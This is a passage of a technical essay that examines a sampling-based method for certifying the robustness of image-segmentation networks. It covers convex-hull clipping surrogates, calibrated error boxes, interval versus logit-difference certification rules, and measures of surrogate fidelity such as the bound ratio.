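$$\min_{\alpha,\,s}\; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad -s \le v(k) - \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j v_j(k) \le s \;\; (k=1,\dots,N), \quad \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j = 1, \quad \alpha_j \ge 0$$

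The unknowns are the t weights and the number s, which bounds the error in every coordinate. The clipped output, CLP(v), is the weighted average of the samples using the weights that minimize s. If v lies in the hull, s is zero and clipping leaves v unchanged. The clipping-block paper prints the condition on the weights as α_j > 0, but an output outside the hull is projected onto the hull's boundary, where some weights have to be zero.

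Each coordinate adds two inequalities to the linear program. A CamVid output has 8,294,400 coordinates, so without compression the program would have 16,588,800 inequalities in 4,001 unknowns. Linear-programming solvers normally use eight-byte numbers, so the 66 billion coefficients would take 531 gigabytes, more than the 512 gigabytes of memory in the machine that Hashemi and colleagues used. Compressing the output to N = 100 coordinates, a value chosen here for illustration, reduces the program to 200 inequalities and 6.4 megabytes.

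The analyst solves a separate program for each of the 8,000 calibration outputs. Only v changes between programs, so a solver can build the program once and reuse it. Hashemi and colleagues solve the programs in parallel batches. Their whole CamVid analysis takes 18.3 minutes on 112 processors, or at most about 15 seconds of processor time per program.

### Choosing the distance

Hashemi and colleagues prefer the largest-coordinate distance because it minimises the maximum error across the logits. They also tried the Euclidean distance, which gives a quadratic program. Solving that program for the OCTA-500 retinal scans ran out of memory on a machine with 540 gigabytes. They then tried projected gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps and moves them back to permitted values after each one, but it started far more threads than the processors could run.

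The memory failure probably came from the way they set up the program. Written out, the squared Euclidean distance is

$$\Big\| y - \sum_j \alpha_j y_j \Big\|^2 = y^{\top}y - 2\sum_j \alpha_j\, y_j^{\top}y + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, y_i^{\top}y_j$$

so the program needs the training outputs only through their inner products. For 4,000 outputs these form a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix of 128 megabytes, however many logits there are, and the same matrix serves every calibration output.

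An analyst could therefore clip raw CamVid outputs onto the hull of the raw training outputs and skip the principal components. The inner products between 8,000 calibration outputs and 4,000 training outputs take 2.7 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, or about 53 seconds at five trillion per second. Computing the clipped outputs from the weights takes at most the same amount of time. The error would then have no residual, but whether the error box would be smaller is an open question.

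Compression also weakens the argument for the largest-coordinate distance. The program minimises the largest error among the N compressed values, but multiplying by A mixes these values, so the largest logit error may not be minimised. Suppose there are four logits, the two directions are (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and the hull is a segment. The compressed errors are (0.2, 0.2) at one end and (0.3, 0) at the other. The program picks the first end, where the logit errors are (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0), although all four would be 0.15 at the second. Multiplying by A does not change the Euclidean length of an error, because A has orthogonal columns of length one.

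The largest-coordinate distance can also give more than one closest point. If the hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the fresh point is (1, 0.5), every point of the segment has a largest error of 1. A simplex solver moves between corners of the set of permitted solutions, so it returns one end of the segment and adds an error of 0.5 in the second coordinate, which choosing (0, 0.5) would avoid. A second program that minimises the remaining errors among the tied solutions would remove this extra error. These choices affect only the width of the error box, not the guarantee.

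### A surrogate that contains the network

The complete surrogate is

$$g(x) = A\;\mathrm{CLP}\big(A^{\top} f(x)\big)$$

and the original network f appears inside it. Computing g(x) means running the whole network, compressing its output and then solving a linear program. People usually build surrogates because they run faster than the original, but this one is always slower. It saves no runs of the network, and nobody would deploy it.

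The projection gives a reachable set without any analysis of f. All outputs of g lie in the hull of the points Av₁ to Av_t, regardless of what the network computes or which perturbation produced the input. By the inclusion argument, adding the error box to this hull gives a probabilistic reachable set for f. The analyst can then discard g and keep only the half-widths of the box, the compressed training outputs and A.

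The same construction can be described without a surrogate. The analyst fixes a hull, measures how far each calibration output lies from its clipped version in each logit, and enlarges the hull until it contains nearly all of these outputs.

The hull requires only sampled outputs, so the perturbation set no longer has to be a low-dimensional box. Hashemi and colleagues perturbed entire images, within a Euclidean ball for CamVid and the lung X-rays and within a box for the retinal scans. The running time depends mainly on the network's time per image and the size of the calibration set, and only slightly on the size or dimension of the perturbation. The method should also work for changes that no weighted sum of noise images can express, such as turning the camera by a random angle of up to two degrees, because the analyst can sample angles and run the network on the resulting images.

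The number of coefficients still matters, but it affects the error instead of the running time. If a complicated perturbation makes the outputs vary strongly in many directions, most new outputs lie far outside the hull of 4,000 samples.

The hull contains the reachable set of g and can be much larger, although Hashemi and colleagues describe the two as the same. For example, if a single coefficient moves the output along a half-circle, the hull of the samples fills almost the whole half-disc, while the clipped outputs all lie on or very near the arc. Calibration cannot detect this extra space because it measures only how far outputs fall outside the hull.

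### Residual and clipping error

The error splits as it does for a trained surrogate, with a clipping error in place of the prediction error:

$$q(x) = \underbrace{y - AA^{\top}y}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{A\big(v - \mathrm{CLP}(v)\big)}_{\text{clipping error}}, \qquad y = f(x),\; v = A^{\top}y$$

If the columns of A are orthogonal and have length one, then AᵀA is the identity matrix and Aᵀ(y − AAᵀy) = Aᵀy − Aᵀy = 0, so the residual is orthogonal to every column of A. The clipping error is a linear combination of those columns, so it is orthogonal to the residual, and the squared lengths of the two add up to the squared length of q. If training has left some overlap between the columns, this sum is no longer exact.

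In the four-logit example, the mean output was (4, 3, 5, 1), the single direction was (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, and the compressed training outputs ran from −2 to 2, so their convex hull is the interval [−2, 2]. Suppose the network deviates slightly from that example's formula and returns (5.3, 4.1, 6.2, −0.2) for a fresh altered image. Subtracting the mean gives (1.3, 1.1, 1.2, −1.2), which compresses to (1.3 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.2)/2 = 2.4. This lies outside the hull, so the program puts all the weight on the training output at 2. Decompressing 2 and adding the mean back gives the surrogate's output, (5, 4, 6, 0), and the error is (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2).

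| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Logit 4 | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Clipping error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared total length. But within a single logit, the parts can reinforce each other, as in the first logit, or partly cancel, as in the second. The error box bounds each logit separately, so its width depends on the sum in each logit, not on the total length.

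### Why all 4,000 points stay

A training output that lies inside the hull of the others adds nothing to it. In the four-logit example, the two outputs at the ends of the range determine the hull, and the other three are redundant. Hashemi and colleagues nevertheless keep all 4,000 training outputs, noting that algorithms for finding the corners of a hull, such as Quickhull, take on the order of t^⌊d/2⌋ steps for t points in d ≥ 4 dimensions. For 4,000 points in ten dimensions, that is about 10¹⁸ steps. In *DeepHull*, Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk found in tests that computing the exact hull of 100,000 normally distributed points became prohibitive beyond nine dimensions.

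These algorithms compute all the faces of the hull, which clipping never uses. A training output is redundant if clipping it onto the hull of the other 3,999 doesn't move it. Checking every output this way takes 4,000 linear programs, half as many as the calibration, so removing redundant points would be feasible. However, it would remove few points, because in many dimensions nearly every point is a corner. Hashemi and colleagues argue this from a growth rate of (log t)ᵈ⁻¹ for the number of corners, but they state that rate as an upper bound, which cannot show that most points are corners.

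By symmetry, the probability that a new output falls outside the hull of 4,000 sampled outputs equals the average share of corners among 4,001 outputs from the same distribution. If one of the 4,001 is set aside at random, it lies outside the hull of the other 4,000 exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all 4,001. So if nearly all training outputs are corners, a new output will almost always fall outside the hull.

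### Hulls in many dimensions

The number of dimensions at which new outputs start to fall outside the hull is easy to get wrong. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) quotes a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As quoted, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of t earlier points tends to one as d grows if t is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if t is below it. This threshold is 3,855 for 34 dimensions and 5,296 for 35, so, taken literally, the hull of 4,000 training outputs would contain nearly every new output in up to 34 dimensions.

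That reading is wrong, because the original theorem is about whether all t points are corners of their hull. The probability that they are tends to one if t is slightly smaller than 2^(d/2), and to zero if t exceeds 2^(d/2) by a little more than a factor of d^(3/4). Above that range, at least one of the points probably lies inside the hull, which is a much weaker result than the hull containing almost every new point. For 4,000 points, the change happens at roughly 18 to 24 dimensions, and in higher dimensions all of them are probably corners.

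The experiments by Balestriero and colleagues also contradict their wording. They built the hull from a million ImageNet training images, using 20 of the 512 internal values that a trained image classifier computes for each picture. The quoted threshold for 20 dimensions is 51 points, yet only 26% of the test images fell inside the hull. The share was 90% with 10 values and 1% with 30.

*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) uses an exact integral to study the expected share of a ball's volume that the hull covers, which is also the probability that a new point falls inside the hull. For 4,000 points, evaluating the integral numerically gives about 7% in 10 dimensions, one in 60,000 in 20 dimensions and less than one in a trillion in 34. The paper's simpler formula for t points in very high dimension d, exp(−(d/2) t^(−2/d)),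 is inaccurate at this size and gives 39% in 10 dimensions.

Network outputs are unlikely to fill a ball evenly. For normally distributed points, *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold number of points that grows like e^(d/2) with the dimension d. Four thousand points correspond to about 17 dimensions, while 100 dimensions would require about 5 × 10²¹ points. With dozens of principal components that all vary appreciably, nearly every calibration output will probably need clipping.

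An output outside the hull does little harm if it is close to the hull. Balestriero and colleagues found that even when a single coefficient moves the output along a bent curve, the number of samples needed for the hull to contain new outputs grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. But a new output on the curve still has close neighbours among the samples. On a half-circle of radius 1, 4,000 random samples lie about 0.0008 apart, and a new output is typically less than a millionth from the chord between its neighbours.

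The distance becomes large when the outputs vary equally in many directions. For example, if the compressed outputs have N = 100 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a new output lies about 10 from the mean. In its direction, the furthest of the 4,000 training outputs extends to only about 3.6, so the Euclidean distance from the new output to the hull is at least about 6.4. Clipping therefore leaves an error of at least about 64% of the output's distance from the mean. The surrogate is then not much better than always predicting the mean output, and the error box has to cover most of the variation.

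The smallest box around the same 4,000 points, with sides parallel to the 100 coordinate axes, would contain about 95% of new points. The hull excludes the box's corners, and the new outputs in this example lie in the excluded space. Clipping works best when a few directions account for nearly all the variation and the samples cover them densely.

### Scales for the error box

As with a trained surrogate, the scales τ_k for the error should come from samples not used to build the surrogate. Each v_j lies in the hull, so the clipping error on a training output is zero and only the residual remains. In the four-logit example, the residuals of the training outputs are also zero, so scales computed from those outputs would all be zero. The constant τ* would not prevent division by zero, because it is a fixed fraction of the average deviation, which would also be zero.

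The problem remains when the residuals are not zero. Suppose the training errors reach 0.01 in one logit and 0.1 in another, and clipping adds 0.2 to the first logit's error on fresh outputs but does not affect the second. If the scales come from the training errors, a fresh error of 0.21 in the first logit gives a score of 21. A threshold of 21 then produces half-widths of 0.21 and 2.1, so the second logit's interval is about twenty times wider than necessary. If the scales come from fresh outputs, they are 0.21 and 0.1, the threshold is close to 1, and both half-widths are about right.

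Using separate samples to set the scales requires more runs of the network. If those runs are impractical, an analyst could instead clip each training output onto the hull of the other 3,999. This gives realistic clipping errors but requires solving 4,000 more linear programs. The residuals would still be somewhat too small, because the same outputs determined A.

### A test with two outputs

Hashemi and colleagues compared the plain box with the enlarged hull on their toy network, which has 784 inputs, 60 hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, and two outputs. The perturbation set is all inputs with values between 0 and 1, and they sampled uniformly from it. They built the hull from 4,000 training samples. The enlarged hull used the same rank and number of calibration samples as the plain box, so it has the same guarantee. They clipped outputs to the hull using the largest-coordinate distance.

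Of a million new outputs, 12 fell outside the enlarged hull and 13 outside the plain box, while the guarantee allows up to 100. The theoretical average is 15 for both methods because it does not depend on the shape of the set, and chance makes such counts vary by several. The counts support the guarantee but give no reason to prefer either method.

The argument for the hull depends on the size of the resulting set. Hashemi and colleagues plot the two sets together to illustrate the accuracy of the surrogate technique, but they do not give the areas. They also built a second plain box with 8,464,287 calibration samples, the second-largest score as the threshold and ε = 0.000002. One new output in a million fell outside it. The paper gives the coverage for this box as 0.9999998, but the stated ε gives 0.999998, and only 0.999998 matches the reported confidence of 0.9999992.

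A test with two outputs doesn't show how the surrogate behaves on a segmentation network. There is nothing to compress, so the residual is zero, and the linear program has four inequalities. Fresh outputs also rarely need clipping. If the outputs were normally distributed, the hull of 4,000 points in a plane would have about 14 corners on average, and by the symmetry argument only about 0.4% of fresh outputs would fall outside it. The surrogate would reproduce the rest exactly, so only about 36 of the 10,000 samples used for the scales would have any error.

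The plain box also compares much better with the hull in two dimensions than in many. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, while a ten-dimensional ball fills 0.25% of the smallest cube around it. The hull can therefore exclude far more volume when there are many outputs, but 4,000 samples then cover the outputs poorly. Which effect is stronger depends on how the network's outputs vary, and the two-output toy network does not test this.

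## Turning the enlarged hull into a verdict for each pixel

The enlarged hull lies in a space with up to millions of dimensions, but a pixel's status depends on only a few of them (twelve in a CamVid image). Hashemi and colleagues therefore reduce the hull to one interval per logit and compare the intervals within each pixel.

### The interval rule

Multiplying the compressed training outputs by A gives the reconstructed training outputs, ŷ_j = Av_j, which are points in the full logit space. Let lb(k) and ub(k) be the lowest and highest values of logit k among them. At any point of the hull, logit k is a weighted average of these t values, so it lies between lb(k) and ub(k). Adding the error box shifts this range by the error centre c(k) and widens it by the half-width σ_k on each side:

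$$\underline{y}(k) = c(k) + lb(k) - \sigma_k, \qquad \overline{y}(k) = c(k) + ub(k) + \sigma_k$$

For each pixel, the algorithm of Hashemi and colleagues finds the class with the highest lower bound. If that bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the other classes, the class scores highest throughout the reachable set, and the pixel is robust if the class is its original label and non-robust if it is not. Otherwise the pixel is unknown.

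The example with two pixels and two classes illustrates the rule. The network returns (4 + s, 3 + s) for the first pixel and (5 + s, 1 − s) for the second, and the five training outputs run from s = −1 to s = 1. Suppose calibration gives every logit an error centre of 0 and a half-width of 0.3, which just covers the error of the fresh output in the clipping example, (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.2).

| | Range of first class in training outputs | Range of second class | Interval of first class | Interval of second class |
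|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | [2.7, 5.3] | [1.7, 4.3] |
| Pixel 2 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 2 | [3.7, 6.3] | [−0.3, 2.3] |

The second pixel is robust because 3.7 exceeds 2.3. The first pixel is unknown because its intervals overlap between 2.7 and 4.3, even though its first class leads the second by exactly 1 in all five training outputs. The two scores rise and fall together, but the rule compares the first class's lowest score, from the altered image at s = −1, with the second class's highest score, from the image at s = 1.

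A better surrogate would not help. With no error at all, the intervals would be [3, 5] and [2, 4], which still overlap.

### Only the bounding box matters

The interval rule uses only lb and ub from the hull. These two lists describe the smallest box around the reconstructed training outputs, so any other set with the same bounding box would give the same verdicts.

This makes the linear programs hard to justify. A cruder surrogate could clip each logit separately, replacing any value of logit k above ub(k) with ub(k) and any value below lb(k) with lb(k). All its outputs lie in the bounding box, so the inclusion argument applies as before. Its error in logit k is the distance from the network's score to the range between lb(k) and ub(k). The clipping block also returns a score in that range, so its error there is at least as large.

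If both surrogates use the same scales and an error box centred on zero, no calibration sample scores higher with the crude surrogate than with the hull, so the threshold is no higher and no interval is wider. The interval rule then certifies every pixel that it certified with the hull, without solving the 8,000 linear programs.

The difference can be large when the outputs vary in many directions. In the earlier example with 100 independent coordinates, clipping to the hull left a large error in new outputs, but the smallest box around the training outputs contained most of them and would leave those with no error. (The crude surrogate needs some care with its scales. Many logits would have no error on the samples that set the scales, so the width of the training range is a safer choice.)

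The extra error that comes with the hull is therefore worth accepting only if the verdict makes use of the hull's shape.

### The difference rule

A label depends on the gaps between scores, so the natural quantity to bound is the gap itself. Let a be the class to certify and b a rival at the same pixel. Every point z of the enlarged hull has the form

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j \hat y_j + c + e, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j = 1,\quad |e(k)| \le \sigma_k$$

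Subtracting coordinate b from coordinate a gives

$$z(a)-z(b) = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j\big(\hat y_j(a)-\hat y_j(b)\big) + c(a)-c(b) + e(a)-e(b)$$

The sum is a weighted average of t gaps, one for each training output, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. The term e(a) − e(b) is smallest when the error lowers a by its full half-width and raises b by its full half-width. Therefore

$$z(a)-z(b) \;\ge\; \min_{j}\big(\hat y_j(a)-\hat y_j(b)\big) + c(a)-c(b)-\sigma_a-\sigma_b$$

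If the right-hand side is positive for all rivals b, class a has the highest logit throughout the enlarged hull.

The bound is exact. The hull contains the training output with the smallest gap, and the box contains the error that lowers a's score and raises b's the most, so some point of the enlarged hull reaches the bound. When the right-hand side is zero or negative, the set includes an output in which b scores at least as high as a, so no rule based only on the set could certify the pixel. Checking the rivals one at a time is also exact, since a has the highest score throughout the set exactly when it scores higher than each rival throughout the set.

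The proof that the difference rule certifies at least as many pixels takes one line. For every training output j, ŷ_j(a) ≥ lb(a) and ŷ_j(b) ≤ ub(b), so

$$\min_{j}\big(\hat y_j(a)-\hat y_j(b)\big) \;\ge\; lb(a)-ub(b)$$

Adding c(a) − c(b) − σ_a − σ_b to both sides turns the left side into the difference rule's bound and the right side into the interval rule's margin, which is the lower bound of a minus the upper bound of b. So whenever the interval rule gives a positive margin against every rival, the difference rule does too. The two are equal if and only if a single training output has both the lowest score for a and the highest score for b.

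In the example, the first pixel's gap is 1 in every training output. Subtracting both half-widths leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the first class always wins and the pixel is robust. The second pixel's gap is 4 + 2s, which has a minimum of 2 at s = −1.

| | Smallest gap in training outputs | Margin, interval rule | Margin, difference rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 2.7 − 4.3 = −1.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Unknown by intervals, robust by differences |
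| Pixel 2 | 2 | 3.7 − 2.3 = 1.4 | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 | Robust by both |

The second pixel's margins are equal because the same altered image gives its first class its lowest score and its second class its highest. For the first pixel, the difference rule works as long as the half-width stays below 0.5, so a better surrogate now helps.

Switching rules does not weaken the guarantee, because both rules rely only on the whole output lying in the enlarged hull. The coverage and confidence of that event stay the same however many comparisons the analyst makes. An analyst who has already calibrated can apply the difference rule to the stored results.

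The difference rule adds little computation. Both rules reconstruct the 4,000 CamVid outputs from 100 directions, which takes 3.3 × 10¹² multiply-adds, or under a second at five trillion per second. The difference rule then computes 7,603,200 gaps in each output, about 30 billion subtractions in total. Processing the image one row of pixels at a time needs only about 184 megabytes of memory.

### Which networks can benefit

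There is reason to expect a pixel's scores to move together, because networks of this kind usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the gaps between those scores. The loss does not constrain their common level, so an alteration may raise or lower all twelve at once. Such a shift widens every interval without changing the label. Hashemi and colleagues report robustness values for the interval rule only, so the number of CamVid pixels that would change from unknown to robust is an open question.

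The choice of rule makes no difference for the lung X-ray and retinal-scan networks. These networks return a single logit per pixel, and the label normally depends on whether that logit is above a fixed threshold. There is no second score to subtract, and an interval already describes one coordinate of the enlarged hull exactly. The two rules also give the same result in the Cityscapes experiment, because it used the plain box, which has no slanted sides. Of the four experiments, the rule could matter only for CamVid.

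The difference rule also applies to trained surrogates, whose reachable set is a star set. VeriVITAL describes the same interval comparison for these sets. A star set is defined by directions and constraints instead of a list of points, so the verifier can't find the smallest gap by checking known samples. It can subtract the row of the direction matrix for b from the row for a and bound the result with a linear program or a quick estimate from the range of each weight.

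### Earlier uses of differences

Verifiers that work from a network's weights have long used gaps between logits. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) first apply the interval rule, bounding each logit separately and subtracting the true class's lower bound from a rival's upper bound. They then tighten the bound by merging the subtraction into the network's last linear layer. For example, suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, and the last layer computes 2h + 1 for sky and 2h + 0.5 for tree. The separate intervals, [1, 3] and [0.5, 2.5], overlap, but subtracting the formulas first shows that sky always leads by 0.5.

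The difference form has since become standard in this line of work. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes that optimal box bounds on the logit differences are enough to verify robustness exactly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the technique's goal as finding lower bounds on those differences.

Other work uses the fact that extremes over a hull lie at its corners. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) bounds the first layer of a network over a convex hull of inputs by passing each corner through that layer, without constructing the hull. At the output, though, it combines separate bounds for each logit. *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) applies both steps of the difference rule in another setting, to mixtures of two sets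 of logits for the same 1,000 items. The 951 items that both sets classify correctly remain correct in every mixture, and a further error in the logits cannot change a correct label if it is smaller than half the correct logit's lead over the next highest.

For a sampled and enlarged hull, the difference rule follows from how the hull and the box are defined, and it carries over to other ways of enlarging the hull. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) adds a ball of radius ρ to the hull of sampled outputs. Within a ball, one score can't fall by ρ while another rises by ρ, because the combined movement would have length √2ρ, which is more than the radius. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2ρ, so a padding of 0.3 would leave the first pixel a margin of 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. The paper sets the radius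 using a known limit on how fast the network's output can change, whereas Hashemi and colleagues set their padding by measuring errors.

### Calibrating the gaps directly

The difference rule still assumes that the errors of a and b reach opposite extremes at the same time, so subtracting both half-widths is too cautious if the errors also move together. The analyst could instead calibrate the error in each gap. The network's label for the original image fixes a at every pixel before any sampling, so a CamVid image has 7,603,200 gaps.

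With the right scales, this can never do worse. Let e(a) and e(b) be the errors of one calibration sample after subtracting the centre, and let R be its score in the original method, so that |e(a)| ≤ Rτ_a and |e(b)| ≤ Rτ_b. If the scale for the gap is τ_a + τ_b, then

$$\frac{|e(a)-e(b)|}{\tau_a+\tau_b} \;\le\; \frac{R\tau_a+R\tau_b}{\tau_a+\tau_b} = R$$

This holds for every gap, so the sample's new score, the largest of these ratios, is at most R. The new threshold is therefore no higher than the old one, and the allowance for each gap is at most σ_a + σ_b. This change has to be made before calibration, unlike the switch from intervals to differences.

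In the clipping example, the fresh output has gap errors of 0.2 and 0.4 in the two pixels, while the difference rule allows for an error of 0.6 in each. If calibration gave half-widths of 0.2 and 0.4 for the gaps, the margins would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 in the first pixel and from 1.4 to 1.6 in the second.

### Pixels that always lose their label

Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as non-robust if its label changes in every altered image, but their algorithm certifies it as non-robust only if it gets the same new label in all of them. A sky pixel that becomes tree in some altered images and building in all the others meets the definition, but the algorithm marks it as unknown.

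The difference rule partly closes this gap. If tree beats sky throughout the enlarged hull, the label is never sky, even if building sometimes beats tree. If no single class beats sky throughout the hull, checking the labels of the training outputs is not enough to rule out sky. Suppose sky always scores 0, while tree and building score 1 and −3 in one training output and −3 and 1 in another. Neither output has the label sky, but halfway between them tree and building both score −1, so sky has the highest score.

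The analyst can check whether the enlarged hull contains such a point by solving a linear program for the weighted average in which sky's strongest rival has the smallest lead. The error box adds no difficulty, because raising sky and lowering all its rivals by their half-widths helps sky as much as possible against every rival at once. For a CamVid image, each program has 4,001 unknowns and eleven main constraints. It is needed only for pixels where sky loses in all the reconstructed training outputs but no single rival beats it in all of them.

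## How closely the surrogate matches the network

The surrogate's fidelity affects the error half-widths σ, which partly determine whether a pixel is classified as robust or unknown. Since the guarantee holds at any fidelity, a valid result does not show that the surrogate matches the network closely. The analyst has to measure fidelity separately, and different measures can give quite different results for the same surrogate.

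### Variance, gaps and labels

The share of variance kept applies to the compression step. With c as the mean output, A as the matrix of N principal components and y₁, y₂, … as fresh outputs, it is

$$1-\frac{\sum_i \lVert (I-AA^{\top})(y_i-c)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i-c\rVert^2}$$

When a surrogate keeps 99% of the variance, the residual is about a tenth as long as the outputs' movement, or 1% of its squared length. The formula does not account for clipping, so a surrogate can keep 99% of the variance and still match the network poorly because most new outputs fall far outside the hull of the training outputs.

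The share also does not show which logits the missing 1% affects. If it is spread evenly, each logit's residual has a standard deviation one tenth of the logit's own, which is harmless for most pixels. If it is concentrated in 1% of the logits, a CamVid surrogate could miss all the variation in all twelve scores of 6,912 pixels.

A measure closer to the verdict compares the error box with the gap between classes. Let z₀ be the centre of the enlarged hull, which is the average reconstructed training output plus the error centre. For a pixel's class a and a rival b, the ratio is

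$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a+\sigma_b}{z_0(a)-z_0(b)}$$

If ρ exceeds 1, the enlarged hull contains an output in which b beats a, and no rule based on that set can certify the pixel. The sky pixel, with a gap of 0.1687 between sky and tree, has a ρ of 0.36 if both half-widths are 0.03 and 1.07 if both are 0.09. A ρ below 1 is not enough for certification, because the hull itself has width. The half-widths grow with the calibration threshold, so values of ρ are comparable only between tests with the same coverage and confidence. After calibration, an analyst can compute ρ for every pixel without running the network again, but Hashemi and colleagues publish neither the half-widths nor the gaps for their segmentation networks.

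Label agreement is the share of pixels to which f and g assign the same label. It is easy to understand but is a poor guide to the error box. A surrogate that returns 0.60 for sky and 0.59 for tree agrees with the network on the sky pixel, although its errors are about 0.09 and 0.07. Even a surrogate with tiny errors may disagree with the network where the top two scores almost tie.

Agreement is also high for surrogates that ignore the input, such as the constant mean output used by the plain box. If one class has a pixel's highest score in every output, it also has the highest score in the mean, so this surrogate agrees with the network on every pixel whose label never changes. In tests where more than 99% of pixels keep their label, its agreement would be above 99% without reproducing any of the change in the network's output.

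### The bound ratio

The bound ratio compares the certified intervals with the outputs that occur. Hashemi and colleagues draw about a million altered images from the perturbation set, run the network on each and record the lowest and highest value of every logit. They then divide the total width of these observed ranges by the total width of the certified intervals:

$$\text{bound ratio} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\overline{\hat y}(k)-\underline{\hat y}(k)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\overline{y}(k)-\underline{y}(k)\big)}$$

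The hats mark the observed limits. Because of the computation a million runs require, the ratio was measured for only one case, a CamVid image with 6% of its pixels darkened, segmented by the network BiSeNet, and it was 0.5328. At the pace of the main experiments, a million runs of BiSeNet would take at most about 25 hours.

A ratio of 0.5328 means that the certified intervals are 1.88 times as wide as the observed ranges, taken over all logits together. If the sky pixel's two scores each move by 0.05 either way in the samples, sky never falls below 0.64 and tree never rises above 0.58. If the certified intervals are 1.88 times as wide, they allow sky to fall to 0.598 and tree to rise to 0.617, so the interval rule returns unknown. When both scores move by w either way, the extra width changes the result only if the scores are between 2w and 3.75w apart. If they are closer than that, the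 result would be unknown even with intervals that fitted the samples exactly.

The ratio can be high even when the bounds on some logits are loose, because logits with wide ranges dominate both sums. If one logit has an observed width of 6 and a certified width of 10, and another has widths of 0.01 and 0.1, the combined ratio is 0.60, although the second logit's certified width is ten times its observed width. The ratio also uses only the intervals, so a thin hull that slants with the outputs has the same ratio as its bounding box, though the difference rule may certify far more pixels with the hull.

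The score also depends on the number of samples, because the observed range can only widen as the analyst draws more. For a normally distributed logit, the largest of 10,000 samples lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, the largest of a million about 4.86, and the largest of 100 million about 5.71. If all logits behaved this way, the certified set that scored 0.53 with a million samples would score 0.42 with 10,000 and 0.63 with 100 million.

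The ratio can exceed 1, because a set with a coverage of 0.999 may miss a thousand outputs in a million, while the observed range includes them all. For a single normally distributed logit, the tightest interval with that coverage extends 3.29 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives a ratio of about 1.48. Covering millions of logits at once requires wider intervals, which lower the ratio.

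The published figure therefore needs a baseline, most obviously the plain box on the same image. Hashemi and colleagues do not report the plain box's bound ratio, but it can be roughly estimated. If the CamVid logits were normal and independent, which is the hardest case for a box among normal distributions, a plain box with scales from 4,000 training outputs would extend about 7.3 standard deviations from the mean and have a bound ratio of about 0.67. Correlation between the logits would raise the ratio.

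Normality is a plausible assumption here because each altered image combines more than 124,000 independent random coefficients, and sums of many small effects tend towards a normal distribution. But the assumption is unverified, and rare large movements in the logits would make the plain box looser. On this calculation, either the real logits have such movements or the surrogate's intervals were wider than the plain box's would have been.

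The same numbers give an estimate of the surrogate's error. The certified interval is the range of the reconstructed training outputs plus the error box. If the 4,000 training outputs and a million fresh ones come from the same distribution, the training outputs should have a narrower range, and compression usually narrows it further. The range of the reconstructed outputs then accounts for at most about 53% of the certified width, and the error box for at least 47%. For normal logits, 4,000 outputs reach about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean and the certified interval about 9.1, so the error box would make up about 60% of the width.

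### Misses in a million samples

The same test also gave an observed miss rate, the share of sampled outputs with at least one logit outside its certified interval. It was 0.00000308, or about 3 per million, where the guarantee allows 1 in 1,000. (A count out of exactly a million would give a whole number of millionths. Three misses in about 974,000 runs would match the published figure.)

The evidence suggests that the error box is conservative, although Hashemi and colleagues call the nonzero rate "a promising indication of a low level of conservatism". With 8,000 calibration samples and the second-largest score as the threshold, a new error falls outside the box at an average rate of 2/8,001, or 250 per million. The observed rate is about 80 times lower. Because the count is so small, the true rate could be as high as nine per million, but only about one calibration set in 400 would produce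 a box with a rate even that low.

The more likely explanation is that the test counted outputs outside the certified intervals, not errors outside the error box. Staying inside the intervals is a weaker requirement. Suppose a logit ranges from 0.65 to 0.75 in the reconstructed training outputs and has an error half-width of 0.05, so its interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80. If the network returns 0.76 and the surrogate 0.70, the error of 0.06 is outside the error box, but 0.76 is well inside the interval. An output leaves the interval only if some logit has a large error and its surrogate value is already near the end of the training range in the direction of that error.

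In the toy network with two outputs, by contrast, the enlarged hull missed 12 outputs in a million, close to the theoretical average of 15. The surplus coverage appeared in the network with millions of logits, where conservatism is supposed to matter most. Clipping each logit separately to its training range would remove this surplus. This surrogate is cruder, but it suits the interval rule because the calibrated event would be the one the rule needs. The intervals would be narrower, and misses would average 250 per million.

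A nonzero miss rate is also a poor measure of the set's width. Three misses could come from three logits whose intervals are slightly too narrow while all the others are far too wide.

### Robustness values in the main experiments

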